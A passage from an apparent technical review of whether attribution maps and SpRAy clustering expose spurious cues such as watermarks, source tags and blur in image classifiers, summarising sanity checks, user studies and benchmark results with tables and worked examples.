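| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.67 / 0.71 |
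| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 / 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.33 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.58 / 0.73 |

The maps highlighted the tag and the stripe when these were present. Guided backpropagation detected the tag best, but it also had the highest false-alarm values for it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps resembled the tag-only map slightly more for normal models (0.76) than for models that relied on the tag (0.71). A reader who saw relevance on the tag in those maps could therefore infer little about whether the model used it.

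Blur was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. How much harder is uncertain, because an appendix table gives known-signal values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on hand X-rays, while the table for all three tasks gives 0.13 to 0.21.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no usable warning on clean images, yet most of the values fall in the range they define as weak similarity, so the two models' maps differed quite a lot. That difference may not help the engineer, because she has only one model, and two sound models trained from different starting points can also produce different maps. But because the maps differed, these numbers alone are not enough to establish the sceptics' main claim.

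The same experiments tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, concept scores, uses concept activation vectors to measure how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. When the researchers tested for the spurious cues, the scores exposed the tag and the stripe but not the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. The second kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, a spurious model's top-ranked training images also had tags, but this exposes the cue only if someone chooses a tagged test image.

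### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the model's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training examples or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

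| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. People who saw only predictions rated both models 4, while people with SmoothGrad maps rated the normal model 4 and the spurious one 3. Adebayo and colleagues mark this result as statistically significant. The maps seem to have made people less confident in the spurious model. Training examples lowered the rating of both models, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

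The warning did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad. Ratings fell as low as 2 only among participants with concept scores. These results fit poorly with the paper's advice that maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, though a general warning helps less than knowing which cue to check.

The participants were 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and 99 people with little or no familiarity with the field. Specialists might have done better. A rating is also an indirect measure, since someone can distrust a model without having found the cue, and a median on a five-point scale doesn't show whether a few people spotted the cue.

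### Cues missing from the inspected image

Suppose a linear model gives a picture 2 points for a horse and 6 for a source tag. A picture with both scores 8, and LRP attributes 75% of that score to the tag. If the tag is removed, the picture scores 2, and LRP attributes all of it to the horse. The second map is correct, because the tag contributed nothing to that prediction, but it looks exactly like the map of a model that recognises horses properly. This is why Delzer and Bender warn about maps that look sound.

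Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, demonstrate the problem with a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep and left the test images unchanged. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. For one of these mistakes, the Grad-CAM map highlighted mainly the sheep. A developer might conclude that an unusual coat or pose had misled the network, when the actual cause was the missing square.

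Their method looks for the cause in the training data. It computes how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on the test image, and how they would have to change for each training image. Training images that call for similar changes get a high score:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{test}}),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{train}})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on an image and $\theta$ are the weights. The method then makes a gradient map of $S$ on the training image to show which pixels link that image to the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

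Bacha and George also varied how common the cue was by adding a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog training images in a set of small pictures of dogs, ships and cars. As this share rose, networks increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, but they still recognised dogs without it until nearly all the training dogs had one. The proportion of the most influential pixels in the training images that lay inside the patch also rose.

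This approach needs a suspicious prediction to start from. The sheep experiment produced many because the test images lacked the square, but a test set from the same source as the training data would usually contain the cue and lead to few such mistakes. Someone also has to recognise the highlighted patch as a cue, which is easy with a bright red square.

A map can sometimes show the position of a cue that is missing from the image, as Grad-CAM did in the textbook demonstration with cars and a white square. But readers can't tell from a highlighted patch of empty background what the training images had there.

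### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more evidence of unknown cues than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggest. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from a single explanation whether the explained model relies on a spurious cue. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is chance.

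The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell \simeq 1 - D_{\text{JS}},$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the maps of spurious and normal models are as two populations. It is 0 if the populations are identical, which leaves the classifier guessing, and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were seldom good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

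They first checked both sets of measures on artificial maps. Ideal maps, which placed all the relevance on a planted stripe or on the object as appropriate, scored 0.823, and maps of pure noise scored 0.512, as they should. On Adebayo and colleagues' known-signal measure, however, the noise maps scored 0.965 and the ideal ones 1.000. On the cause-for-concern measure, the noise maps scored 0.996 and the ideal ones 0.991. Noise can therefore score nearly the same as a perfect explanation, even though the sceptics' rule of thumb puts unrelated images below 0.1. The similarity values evidently depend a lot on the kind of image, so it is risky to judge the level of danger from them.

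For the main experiment, Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30, using new images. The table gives its accuracy with integrated gradients for all images and for the hardest ones, which lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it.

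| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

Influential training examples did somewhat better than maps on dSprites (0.795 to 0.887) and worse on 3dshapes (0.675 to 0.867). Extracted concepts ranged from 0.569 to 0.744.

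On 3dshapes, the classifier could nearly always detect whether the model relied on the cue from a single map of an image without it. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could use. This supports part of the sceptics' case, because they were also asking what a human reader would notice.

The classifier also learned from the maps of 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or normal, all for the same cue. That cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody pointed it out on the image. An engineer with one model and no idea what might be wrong cannot train such a classifier. The spurious and normal models learned from different training images, so the classifier may have detected some side effect of that difference instead of reliance on the cue.

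### Later user studies

People do better when they know what to look for. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* describes a study in which participants knew about a black border around an image and had to decide whether it had influenced a prediction. They answered correctly more often with concept relevance propagation than with LRP, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or SHAP, a method based on hiding parts of the image.

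Results were very different for a less visible bias in *Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025), which showed 40 people LRP maps from pairs of face-recognition models. In each pair, one model was trained on balanced data, while the other's training data showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. Participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when the other model's bias involved dark-skinned faces. When it involved light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time. Their confidence did not reliably track which model was fair.

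This result extends the sceptics' findings to LRP, which the 2022 study did not cover. However, the bias was an unusual link between skin colour and head pose. Because no single region of a face corresponds to that link, the result is stronger evidence about biases of this kind than about copyright tags.

Seeing a map that highlights the wrong feature may not change people's judgement. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial in which hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases, some of them with the help of deliberately biased models. The maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the clinicians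 were asked to diagnose the cases rather than audit a model, and each had a model's help with only six cases.

Part of the difficulty is reading the explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 people artificial explanations of a classifier for made-up time series, so that prior knowledge could not help. Even when the explanations were entirely correct, only some participants predicted the classifier's output well above chance. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) recruited 1,150 people and found that participants who saw uninformative heatmaps predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately than those who saw none.

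*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps and found that the most common outcome was no effect. Some studies found benefits, and the results varied with the task, the images and the people. The maps also tended to make people agree with a model, even when it was wrong.

### What carries over to clustering

With SpRAy, the engineer doesn't have to open a tagged X-ray by luck, which removes one of the sceptics' obstacles. The analysis includes every X-ray in the class and may put the tagged ones in a cluster of their own. SpRAy's discovery of the padding at the edges of the aeroplane pictures is the best evidence that it can reveal a cue nobody suspected.

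Clustering can reveal a cue only if the images contain it. In the sheep experiment, no test image had the red square, so clustering the test maps would not have revealed it. If every sheep in the training images had the square, clustering the training maps might not have separated it either, since all the maps could share the same pattern. A person would then have to notice the square by looking at the main cluster. Clustering is therefore most useful when a cue appears in some images of a class but not in others.

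A blurred background poses a different problem because it produces no compact bright spot in the attribution maps, and SpRAy can only group what those maps record. Adebayo and colleagues briefly examined another automatic method, which cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and failed for the stripe and the blur. SpRAy doesn't need to segment the image, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but it could still have trouble separating a cue without clear edges.

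False alarms could remain after clustering. If a method highlights tags even for models that ignore them, the tagged images may form a cluster even when the model is sound. This did not happen with the LRP maps of the horse photographs, which showed no tag cluster for the network that ignored the tag. The high false-alarm values come from gradient-based maps, so they do not measure how often SpRAy would mislead, but they are a reason to test a cluster by editing images.

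Someone also has to interpret each cluster, and a study of groups of images gives some cause for concern. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. Each decision came with five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared a feature with the original, such as the person's distance from the tracks, this meant that the AI used that feature. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

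Participants gave higher ratings when the AI used relevant features. For distance from the tracks, the average rating was 60.1 when all the images matched and 48.5 when they varied. The background was irrelevant, so an AI that relied on it should have received lower ratings, but the ratings did not differ significantly (55.0 with a constant background and 53.6 with a varied one). Only five participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred constant ones. When distance varied, participants even rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

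The repetition was obvious, and an instruction video had warned participants that images could be too similar. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the visible features mattered for danger instead of asking what the AI was using. An inspector could make the same mistake with a cluster of pictures of boats on water, because the grouping looks sensible.

Müller and Klausing's participants were novices who rated performance and were not told to look for a cue. A trained inspector using the ViRelAy viewer has advantages over them, because she can check the heatmaps and knows she is looking for a cue. A fairer test would give people who don't know the planted cue either SpRAy clusters or the same number of randomly chosen maps, and ask them to name what the model relies on.

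Another option is to automate more of the judgment. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) criticises the dependence on human inspection and proposes tracing the links between concepts inside an image network. The method flags a concept as spurious if the network relies on it to predict a class, even though the two rarely occur together in an unbiased environment. The engineer would no longer need to recognise the cue on a map, but someone would have to decide what an unbiased environment looks like.

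## Whether an attribution map shows what the model uses

Relevance on a tag shows that the model treats the tag as evidence for the label only if the map depends on what the model has learned, the model's output depends on the tag, and the tag carries information about the label. Any of these three claims can be false even when the map looks convincing.

### Maps of randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on the trained model at all. In one test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps at each stage. In the other, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. If the map of such a network looks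 like the map of one trained on the real labels, it reveals little about what the second network learned from those labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, which fits the method's high false-alarm values in the later experiments with planted tags.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. After the researchers randomised several blocks of an ImageNet network, the shape of a bird was still visible in its map, and ranking the pixels by absolute score gave much the same order as before. When the scores kept their signs, however, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

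This happens because integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input image remains visible in the map. Suppose three pixels have the values 0, 0 and 5. Random gradients of 2, −3 and −1 give scores of 0, 0 and −5, while another random set of 1, 4 and 2 gives 0, 0 and 10. The third pixel stands out both times, but the sign of its score changes. LRP's ε-rule raises the same concern, because in some simple networks it gives exactly the product of gradient and input.

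An edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model, also produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues explain this using a network with a single layer of small filters, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neurons around it are active. Across a plain surface the same neurons are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, and it changes at edges. Someone may therefore take the outline of a horse in a map as a sign that the network recognises horses, even though an edge detector would have drawn much the same outline.

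### Why the randomisation tests can misjudge a method

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that some methods that did poorly on these tests did well on another. They blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants identified the regions that mattered to the prediction much better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did.

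One reason for the mismatch is that the randomisation test rewards noise. It often uses the structural similarity index to compare maps $A$ and $B$, and this index contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, the factor is about 0.005, so the maps count as almost completely different. A method that returned fresh noise every time would pass with top marks, and gradient maps of deep networks are rather noisy.

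The other reason is that randomising the upper layers does not erase everything the network does. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output respond to it, and a correct map will leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers are also likely to influence the output strongly, even when the weights above are random. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, its class scores stayed correlated with the original ones, so a correct map would not have changed completely.

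They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Several of them helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the point about noise follows from the formula. They acknowledge that their own occlusion test is also imperfect, because blurred patches make a picture less realistic.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, where the training labels determined which object mattered. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a particular purpose.

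### Relevance on conspicuous features

A map can depend on the trained network and still highlight a tag mainly because the tag is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with three versions of a collection of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks.

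The networks trained on confounded data learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same imbalance but 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test set.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test picture with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, two variants of LRP, deconvolution (an early relative of guided backpropagation) and gradient SHAP, which is similar to integrated gradients. One LRP variant, the αβ-rule, weights positive and negative contributions separately. They gave it the same settings Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for their neural network.

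For each map, they took the absolute values of the scores and calculated the watermark's relative relevance, the ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for the ball and paddle in Breakout. The ratio was typically about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever data the network had trained on. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of the relevance.

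The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explains, for the networks trained on confounded and balanced data.

| Method | Whether the test picture has the watermark | Whether the watermark was informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, ε-rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 67% | 3% |

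All five methods gave the watermark slightly more relevance when it was informative. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to help someone reading a single map. The watermark received the most relevance in networks trained without watermarks.

Relevance on a tag is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to associate the tag with a label. The maps may not have misrepresented the networks, though. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 on the balanced test set, so the unfamiliar watermark affected their output and some relevance on it was justified. Dropping the signs of the relevance scores may also have hidden a difference between networks. If a network uses the watermark as evidence for "dog", the watermark should get mostly positive relevance for that class, while in another network it might get a mixture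 of positive and negative scores.

In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding and trained new networks. High numbers now stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with gradient SHAP and LRP's ε-rule, the watermark now lowered the relevance of the area it covered. The same happened with integrated gradients for the networks trained on confounded or balanced data. This is probably because these methods, as used here, tend to scale a pixel's score by its numerical value, and the bright watermark now had low values. With deconvolution and the αβ-rule, the watermark still raised the relevance.

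Changing the brightness of whole pictures had a similar effect. In a task with animals and vehicles, every method except deconvolution assigned more relevance to the lightness channel in brightened pictures than in darkened ones, whether or not brightness had been informative in training.

Clark and colleagues warn that the same bias may explain some well-known successes, including the Atari maps, because the important objects in these games stand out against plain backgrounds. A map could highlight the ball in Breakout just because it is a bright spot on black. But relevance on the tunnel rose during training even though the frames stayed the same, so the tunnel's appearance alone cannot explain the rise. The warning applies better to single maps from a fully trained agent, like those for Video Pinball.

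The study is limited because it used small convolutional networks and default settings and did not control how informative the cats and dogs themselves were. It still directly tests the inference that an inspector makes from a highlighted tag.

### Relevance on inputs that cannot matter

It is difficult to prove that a network ignores something in a photograph. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, built networks for which they could prove that something was ignored. These networks predict a direction, such as where a person is looking. They first output a vector, and a fixed formula called a decoder then turns it into a direction by discarding its length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8).

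Each test image had two halves, which passed through separate branches of the network. The first half determined the direction and the second only the length, so the second could not change the prediction. Standard gradient-based maps, including Grad-CAM, still placed between 24% and 72% of their attribution on the second half. The share was highest for directions in three-dimensional space and lowest for rotations. When Bin Zaqy and Bent computed the maps through the decoder, so that the maps explained the direction itself, the share fell to 0.04% or less.

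The standard maps correctly explained the coordinates, which depend on both halves. The error is to treat them as explanations of the prediction. This error is likely to be smaller in ordinary networks, where the same neurons handle both kinds of information. In 35 training runs, the researchers gradually mixed features from the relevant half into the branch for length. As they did so, the difference between the standard and corrected maps in the share of attribution on the relevant half fell from 0.63 to 0.40.

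Removing this error does not guarantee a good map, because a map can exclude every irrelevant input and still miss much of what drives the prediction. For networks that estimate an object's rotation, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the prediction moved. It moved by 48.9 degrees on average with the standard target, and by 49.2 degrees with a target that ignored the discarded information but reduced the rotation to one number. Only a target that kept the full change in rotation did clearly better, at 63.0 degrees.

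### Features that help without being informative

Suppose a model has two inputs. The first is a signal plus noise, and the second contains the same noise alone:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}.$$

The signal is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the noise is independent of the class. The model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise and leaves only the signal. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are 3 and 2. They contribute +3 and −2, for an output of 1.

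| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | +2 | −1 |

On its own, $x_2$ does not help predict the class, because each of its values occurs once with each signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. If the model used only the sign of $x_1$, it would get only two of the four cases right.

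*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still use the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. A network could use a watermark that overlaps an animal in a photograph in the same way, by learning to subtract it from the animal underneath.

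*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attributions that are faithful to the model from those that are faithful to relationships in the data, and argues that the choice depends on the application. The contribution of −2 describes the model correctly, because the model subtracts $x_2$. But a reader who takes $x_2$ for a spurious cue is wrong, because a spurious cue has to be associated with the label in the data, and $x_2$ is not. A developer who then forced the model to ignore $x_2$ would make it worse without removing any Clever Hans strategy.

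Haufe and colleagues argue that a method for diagnosing models should highlight a feature only if that feature is associated with the label. Many popular methods don't meet this requirement, including LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and the plain gradient. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives this mathematically for several methods, using a slightly more general version of the example.

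One method that passed was the activation pattern, which scores each input of a linear model by its covariance with the output. In the table, this covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. But looking at one feature at a time can miss combinations, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out. If the label depends only on whether two features match, each feature may be useless alone but essential together with the other.

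The requirement seems too strict to justify rejecting LRP for finding spurious cues. An inspector can use the map to find a feature and then count how often it occurs in each class. The map cannot replace this count. Lapuschkin and colleagues also went back to the data after noticing the source tag.

### Baseline, sign, target and smoothing

Several settings can change a map while the model and the picture stay the same.

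Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. Suppose a tag has black lettering, with pixel values of 0, and a linear model gives these pixels a weight of −2. With a black baseline, each pixel scores $(0 - 0) \times (-2) = 0$, and the lettering is missing from the map. With a white baseline of 1, each pixel scores $(0 - 1) \times (-2) = 2$, and the lettering is prominent.

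*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet pictures. On a quality measure where higher is better, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. Averaging over many baselines, as DeGrave and colleagues did for their X-rays, makes the map less dependent on any one of them.

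The sign of an attribution score shows whether a feature counts for or against the output. A heatmap of absolute values would show the contributions +3 and −2 as two bright spots, as if both supported the prediction. Summing the scores over a region can hide both contributions, since +3 and −2 add up to only 1.

An attribution map depends on its target, which is the output it explains. If a bright sky adds 2 points to the score of every class, it does not favour horses over any other class, and the predicted probabilities stay the same. A map of the "horse" score still gives the sky a relevance of 2, while a map of the difference between the "horse" and "person" scores gives it zero.

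Smoothing can also change the scores. If the gradient at a pixel is 4 for the original picture but averages 1 over the noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives that pixel a score of 1. Sarpong and Commey explain that the smoothed map describes the model's behaviour on pictures close to the original, which may differ from its behaviour on the original.

Attribution methods disagree, which is unsurprising given so many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two maps only if both maps use the same settings.

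### Editing the feature

None of these settings for computing the map affects the model's output. The deciding test of whether the model uses a feature is therefore to add or remove the feature and measure how the prediction changes, as it was for the source tag on the horse photographs.

The result of an editing test depends on how the researcher edits the picture. A grey box over a tag hides the tag, but the model may react to the box itself. Sarpong and Commey describe one remedy, which is to remove the highest-scoring pixels from all the pictures, train a new model, and see whether it loses more accuracy than after random removals. But a new model can learn to use other features, so this tests which pixels carry information about the label, not which ones the original model used. To check an existing model, it is better to try several replacements for the same feature.

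Editing inputs is not enough to distinguish a spurious cue from a suppressor. Setting $x_2$ from 2 to 0 in the first row of the table changes the output from 1 to 3, so the model uses $x_2$. Wilming and colleagues found that tests based on removing features assign importance to suppressors for this reason. But if the noise itself rises from 2 to 5, both inputs rise by 3 and the output stays at 1.

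To tell whether a network uses a feature that its attribution map highlights, one can measure how performance changes when the feature no longer goes with the label. In the experiment with cats and dogs, breaking the link between watermark and label lowered the AUC of the networks trained on confounded data from 0.92 to 0.79. The networks trained on balanced data, where the watermark did not predict the label, did equally well on pictures with and without watermarks, even though their maps highlighted the watermark almost as strongly.

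## Whether the groups match the model's strategies

Even if every attribution map in a class is accurate, clustering may sort the maps by something other than the model's strategies, or leave two strategies in one group. Researchers can check for this by comparing the clusters with a cue whose presence in each image is already known. Delzer and Bender did this with SpRAy while comparing correction methods, most of which need to know which images contain the cue. The clusters matched the cue closely when it was simple, but poorly or not at all when it was more complex.

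### Five datasets with known cues

Each dataset had two classes and one cue that Delzer and Bender knew about.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Tell whether a small red square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Tell whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark in the lower right corner |
| CelebA Blond | Tell whether a person is blond | Gender |
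| Camelyon17 | Detect breast cancer metastases in tissue | Tint, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Tell whether an ovarian follicle is primordial (at rest) or growing | Size of the follicle |

Squares consists of small artificial pictures with the red square at a random position. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, to which Delzer and Bender added the watermark. The cue in Follicles is size, which arose naturally. Growing follicles are usually larger, but the valid criterion is the number of cell layers around them.

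Delzer and Bender made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, 490 of the 500 images in one class had one value of the cue, and 490 of the 500 in the other class had the opposite value. This left a minority group of 10 in each class, with 8 images for training and 2 for validation. In the asymmetric version, the cue divided one class evenly, so only the other class had a minority group of 10. Follicles has 1,507 images, too few to select from, so they used it unchanged. Its minority groups are larger, with 155 large primordial follicles and 117 small growing ones.

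For each version, they trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, from random weights. They then used concept relevance propagation to compute attributions for all training and validation images, clustered the attributions, and compared the groups with the true values of the cue.

### How closely the groups matched the cues

The table shows the results for the minority groups. Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on plots of the spectral embedding because automatic clustering rarely worked. The counts of correct images are calculated from the percentages they report.

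| Dataset and version | Minority group | True size | Images in SpRAy's group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
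| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer, less common hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, less common hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Primordial, large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles | Growing, small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

For Squares, the groups contained 28 of the 30 minority images. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond, for the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling, or for the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17. In asymmetric Camelyon17, where the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, only about two thirds of the labels for those images were right, compared with half for guessing.

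The Follicles results need some caution. The paper's results table lists 660 large growing follicles, but its description of the collection gives only 459.

Every picture in CelebA Smiling has a watermark, which is bold in most pictures of smiling people and faint in most of the others. Only 10 of the 500 "Not Smiling" pictures had a bold watermark. SpRAy's group for these contained 30 pictures, but only 6 of them had a bold watermark, so it missed 4 and wrongly included 24.

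Overall, the labels were right for 472 of the 500 "Not Smiling" pictures, or 94.4%. Labelling all 500 as having a faint watermark would have been right 98% of the time without identifying any of the exceptions. When groups are this small, overall accuracy can be high even if the labels identify them poorly.

The same 30 pictures would be more useful to someone looking for a cue, because six of them had a bold watermark, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random selection of 30. The example heatmaps that Delzer and Bender show also have strong relevance on the watermark, positive for "Smiling" and negative for "Not Smiling". A person reading individual heatmaps could probably have found this cue, even though the clusters did not separate the pictures well.

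### Why some groups were hard to separate

Delzer and Bender had expected better results for the watermark, since SpRAy's best-known success was finding the source tags on horse photographs. A source tag is either present or absent, but the watermark's opacity could take any value from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the boundary between faint and bold at 0.5. Pictures at 0.49 and 0.51 look almost the same, and the model probably treats them alike, but they count as different groups. Many follicles also lay close to the boundary between small and large.

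This cannot be the whole explanation, because background brightness in Squares was also continuous and had the same boundary. But the background fills most of the picture, while the watermark covers a small area and can blend into whatever is behind it.

The groups' small size is another likely cause. Ten pictures of faces may differ too much to produce a common pattern. A group of 10 is also too small to form a separate cluster in a graph that links each map to 10 others, as in the ImageNet analysis. But SpRAy can miss larger groups too, such as the coloured eights that made up 20% of their class in the test by Anders and colleagues.

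Gender is harder because it involves many features, such as beards, hairstyles and makeup, none of which belongs to only one gender. A network that uses beards in some pictures and long hair in others has several strategies, and none of them would match the gender labels exactly. Clusters could then describe the model correctly and still score badly. The CelebA Blond networks also relied less on their cue than most of the others, with average group accuracies of 72.7% and 76.2%. This explanation does not apply to the watermark, because the network trained on the symmetric version had an average group accuracy of 51.3%, close to the 50% it would get by using the watermark alone.

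Sometimes a more noticeable feature determined the clusters. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric version all of them showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the healthy images by the bar instead of by tint, so there are no labels for that class. In the plots for CelebA Blond, people often clustered by background colour instead of by gender.

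### Layers, settings and hand-drawn clusters

The choice of network layer affected the labels more than any other setting. For symmetric Squares, attributions from layer 6 of 13 produced two clear groups, one with dark backgrounds and one with bright ones. Attributions from layer 12, just before the final classification, split the majority into fragments and matched the brightness less closely. For the other datasets, layers near the end usually worked best. Simple cues may therefore be easier to separate in earlier layers, but choosing a layer on this basis requires already knowing how simple the cue is.

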